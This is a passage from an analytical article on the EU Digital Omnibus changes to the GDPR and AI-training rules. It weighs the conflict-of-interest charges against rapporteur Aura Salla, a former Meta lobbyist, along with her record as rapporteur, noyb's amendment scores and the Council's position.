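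One change is to the definition of personal data. The GDPR protects any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Organisations often pseudonymise such data by replacing names with codes and keeping the key separately. Suppose a hospital sends coded patient records to a software company but keeps the key. Under the Commission's text, the records would still be personal data for the hospital, but not for the company if it had no means of working out who the patients were. The company could then use them without following the GDPR. *Ranking*, by the Vienna privacy group noyb, warns that the Commission's plan would put even online advertising outside the GDPR, since advertisers often follow people by code numbers instead of names.

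The other change concerns AI training. A company needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent, to use personal data. Another ground, "legitimate interest", lets it use the data without asking if it has a lawful purpose, needs the data for that purpose, and does not override the rights and interests of the people concerned. It is up to them to object. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* explains that companies could rely on this ground to train and operate AI systems under certain conditions. The bill would also let some sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, stay in a training set if removing it would take disproportionate effort.

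Meta has a direct stake in the AI clause. Since May 2025 it has trained its models on the public posts of adult users in the EU, citing legitimate interest as its legal ground, and the bill would give this practice firmer legal support. The new definition of personal data would probably help Meta less, because it knows who most of its users are.

### What a rapporteur can decide

ITRE shares responsibility for the bill with the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), which normally handles data protection. The EPP chose Salla as ITRE's rapporteur, and her appointment became public on 11 February 2026. LIBE's rapporteur is Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian Social Democrat and former foreign minister.

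After the two rapporteurs write a first draft, other MEPs propose amendments, and the rapporteurs look for compromises with "shadow rapporteurs", who negotiate for the other political groups. The two committees vote on the result, and the full Parliament can overturn it before talks with the Council begin.

Salla has one vote in committee and one in the full Parliament, and she needs Kaljurand's agreement for anything in a joint draft. Her influence comes from writing the text that other MEPs amend, proposing compromises, and taking part in the final negotiations with governments. That influence is considerable, but other MEPs can see most of how she uses it and can vote down what she proposes.

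### The watchdogs' letter

On 25 February 2026, seven watchdog groups asked ITRE's coordinators, the MEPs who manage the committee's work for their political groups, to withdraw the appointment. The signatories were Transparency International EU, Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl, SOMO, The Good Lobby, BLOOM and Observatoire des multinationales. Some claims in the letter, which Engelbrecht-Bogdanov published, are much stronger than others.

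The groups write that Salla lobbied on EU privacy rules as head of Meta's Brussels office, and she almost certainly did. They add that many of her former colleagues still lobby MEPs for Meta and that the company could exploit these ties. That worry about access is reasonable, but it is a prediction.

They also write that Meta received seven fines under the GDPR in five years, totalling €2.6 billion. The total matches the Irish data protection authority's fines on Facebook and Instagram between 2022 and 2024, but seems to leave out two fines on WhatsApp that would bring it to about €2.85 billion. The largest fine, €1.2 billion in May 2023, was for sending Europeans' data to the United States under the standard contractual clauses that the company had fought to keep while Salla ran its Brussels office. The fines are a good reason to think that Meta wants a looser GDPR, but they are weak evidence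 against Salla herself, who was in charge of lobbying and was not responsible for Facebook's compliance with the law.

Salla met Meta as an MEP in September 2024 and January 2025, according to the letter. Both meetings took place at least ten months before the Commission published the bill and more than a year before she became rapporteur. MEPs may meet lobbyists but must publish the meetings, and the groups do not accuse her of hiding these two. Any contact since February 2026 would be much more relevant. Rapporteurs must include an annex to their report listing the organisations and people who gave them input, so Meta should appear there if it has contributed.

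The claim about defence shares raises doubts about how carefully Salla discloses her interests, though it has nothing to do with Meta. According to Engelbrecht-Bogdanov's text, she sold her shares in a defence company in April 2025, after the investigative website Follow the Money reported on them, and had never listed them in her declaration of private interests. MEPs were discussing a major increase in subsidies for the defence industry at the time. Parliament's Code of Conduct requires MEPs to declare any shareholding with "potential public policy implications", and sets no minimum value. If the groups' account is correct, Salla should probably have declared the shares. The code also requires Parliament's president to ask for clarification if they learn that a declaration may be substantially wrong. The groups knew of no official investigation.

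### The declaration that left out Meta

The letter's most serious charge concerns the form Salla filed as rapporteur on 12 February 2026, a day after her appointment became public. The groups say she broke Article 3 of the code by not listing her Meta job there as a potential conflict. Salla's *Declaration on awareness of conflicts of interest* (2026) describes no conflict and does not mention Meta, but it is doubtful that Article 3 required her to mention it.

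Until 2023, an MEP proposed as rapporteur had to disclose "any actual or potential conflict of interest". The European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament's Rules of Procedure* (2024) shows that MEPs dropped those words. A proposed rapporteur now states whether he or she "is aware of having a conflict of interest" and, if so, describes it. The code of conduct defines a conflict as a situation in which family, emotional life, economic interest or any other private interest may improperly influence an MEP's work.

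The word "may" keeps part of the old idea of a potential conflict. But a job that ended three years ago is hard to call a private interest unless some tie remains, such as shares, deferred pay or a promise of future work. The groups allege none of these. A close friendship with someone who still lobbies for Meta might also count, but having worked together does not prove one.

The code covers former jobs separately, in the declaration of private interests, where MEPs must list their occupations from the three years before they took office. For Salla that period began in July 2021, so it includes her last 21 months at Meta. The rules therefore make a recent job public without treating it as a conflict. The European Parliament's *Interpretations of Article 3(5), first subparagraph, and Article 8 of Annex I* (2025) confirms that a rapporteur must also file a conflict declaration for each bill,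 unless she has filed a general one for several similar bills. Salla filed a declaration specifically for the Digital Omnibus.

If Salla had declared a conflict, she could still have become rapporteur, but only if a majority in ITRE had voted that the conflict did not prevent her from acting in the public interest. She might well have won that vote, but MEPs would have had to discuss the Meta job and take responsibility for the appointment. Under the current rules, the committee votes on a conflict only when the candidate reports one.

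### Her answer and other MEPs' views

In an interview on the day of the letter, Salla denied any bias and pointed to her transparency declarations, which she said she had filed correctly, according to Table.Media's *Digital omnibus* (2026). In The Brussels Times' *Ex-Meta lobbyist put in charge of EU's digital rules*, she said she was "honoured" by the appointment. She said her priority was to make EU digital rules clear and workable and to support Europe's competitiveness, while continuing to protect people's rights.

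Her point about the declarations is a good answer to the claim that she broke Article 3 over Meta, but it is much less convincing on the defence shares. A correctly completed declaration also doesn't settle her critics' wider concern that someone who spent three years making Meta's case may still see privacy law from the company's side, even without bad intent or a continuing tie.

Sara Matthieu, a Belgian Green on ITRE, called the appointment "unacceptable" and backed the demand to replace Salla. She argued that Meta had spent years fighting the data protection rules that Salla would now negotiate. Yvan Verougstraete, a Belgian liberal and vice-chair of the committee, said the appointment raised legitimate questions but that Salla's experience could be "an asset". Comparing her to a poacher turned gamekeeper, he told The Brussels Times that someone who knows the platforms' strategies from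 the inside can anticipate their methods and help to regulate them better.

That comparison works only if the gamekeeper wants to catch poachers, and Salla mainly wants to lighten the rules. Her knowledge would still help in judging which duties achieve little, or in spotting loopholes that platforms would exploit. Verougstraete was also more cautious than his comparison suggests. He called for "extra vigilance", said it was up to Salla to show that she was acting in the general interest, and criticised the EPP for seeming more attentive to large technology companies than to citizens. He relied on other MEPs to debate and amend her work. The EPP declined to comment, and Meta did not answer the newspaper's questions.

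ITRE's coordinators did not withdraw the appointment, and Salla went on to prepare the draft report with Kaljurand.

### What she has done as rapporteur

The joint draft of June 2026 went against what Salla's critics had feared. It would strengthen privacy protections and roll back measures meant to ease GDPR compliance, according to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*. The rapporteurs formally presented it in July, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*. Salla would have had little reason to put her name to the draft if she were simply doing Meta's work.

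Salla shares credit for that draft with Kaljurand, however, who may deserve more of it. In Tar's *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (2026), Kaljurand says the reform should leave the definition of personal data alone. She also criticises governments for failing to agree and warns that further delay could weaken the legislation. Because Salla and Kaljurand had to agree on a text, the draft is evidence of what Salla was willing to accept, which may be quite different from what she would have written alone.

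Salla herself argued in committee that European AI firms need more training data. This fits her general case for competitiveness, and European developers do compete with American companies that have far more data and money. But the AI clause would also apply to Meta, which already holds years of posts from much of Europe's population. A start-up has no such store and would benefit mainly when it collects data from the open web or buys it. The clause could therefore help European firms without doing much to close the gap between them and Meta.

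MEPs tabled 1,840 amendments to the bill. Those in Salla's name are a better guide to her preferences than the joint draft, though MEPs often sign amendments that colleagues or staff have written. In October noyb graded more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and to the ePrivacy Directive, the EU law behind cookie banners. The results appear in GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, where an MEP's score is the number of changes that raise privacy protection minus the number that lower it. Salla scored -35, which put her eighth on a list of 76 "privacy offenders". Axel Voss, a German EPP member, was first.

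| | Lower protection | No effect on score | Raise protection | Score | Share that lower protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aura Salla | 43 | 43 | 8 | -35 | 46% |
| Axel Voss | 76 | 26 | 9 | -67 | 68% |
| Oliver Schenk | 52 | 25 | 0 | -52 | 68% |
| EPP as a whole | 248 | 100 | 24 | -224 | 67% |
| Social Democrats as a whole | 25 | 105 | 37 | +12 | 15% |

Salla ranks high on the list partly because she signed many amendments. The share of her amendments that would lower protection is smaller than the EPP's overall, but about three times the Social Democrats'. She looks like a fairly moderate member of a group that wants looser privacy rules. Her years at Meta may have contributed to her views, but Voss and others who never ran the company's Brussels office went further.

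There are good reasons to treat these numbers with caution. noyb is a campaign group that applies its own criteria, and its chairman, Max Schrems, has spent more than a decade fighting Facebook over privacy. His complaint led to the ruling that struck down Privacy Shield. The score gives minor and major changes equal weight, and a change that lowers protection may help a small Finnish company more than Meta. It is unclear whether Salla's total includes the changes in the joint draft. If it does, the amendments that are hers alone could be much closer to the EPP average.

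### The Council's position and the pause in Parliament

The governments reached their common position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, add standards for pseudonymisation, and make AI training easier. Rudl writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), published by the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, that the Council would make data easier to use in most cases, often at the expense of data protection.

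The Commission's new definition of personal data has therefore lost the support of both governments and Kaljurand, and is unlikely to survive in its original form. The AI clause is much more likely to survive. Salla wants to give developers more data, and the Council's position is similar, which is another reason not to read her view as a sign of Meta's influence.

Parliament has to settle its own position before it can negotiate with the Council. The aim was a committee vote before February 2027, but that date is now in doubt. *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv dated 7 December 2026, reports that Parliament's talks have paused because of divisions inside the EPP. The federation has an interest in the outcome. Its *Näringslivets uppmaning till medlemsstaterna* called in June for a fresh start to restore the Commission's original ambition, and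 the federation published the news of the pause alongside seven amendments that Nordic business groups want.

The reason for the EPP's division is not publicly clear. One plausible cause is that the joint draft tightens privacy protection, while some EPP members have proposed amendments to loosen it. If so, the dispute would concern Salla's work as rapporteur, and some of her colleagues might think she had conceded too much to Kaljurand. There is no sign that her past at Meta caused the pause. noyb still listed her as ITRE's co-rapporteur in October, and nothing since indicates that the EPP has replaced her.
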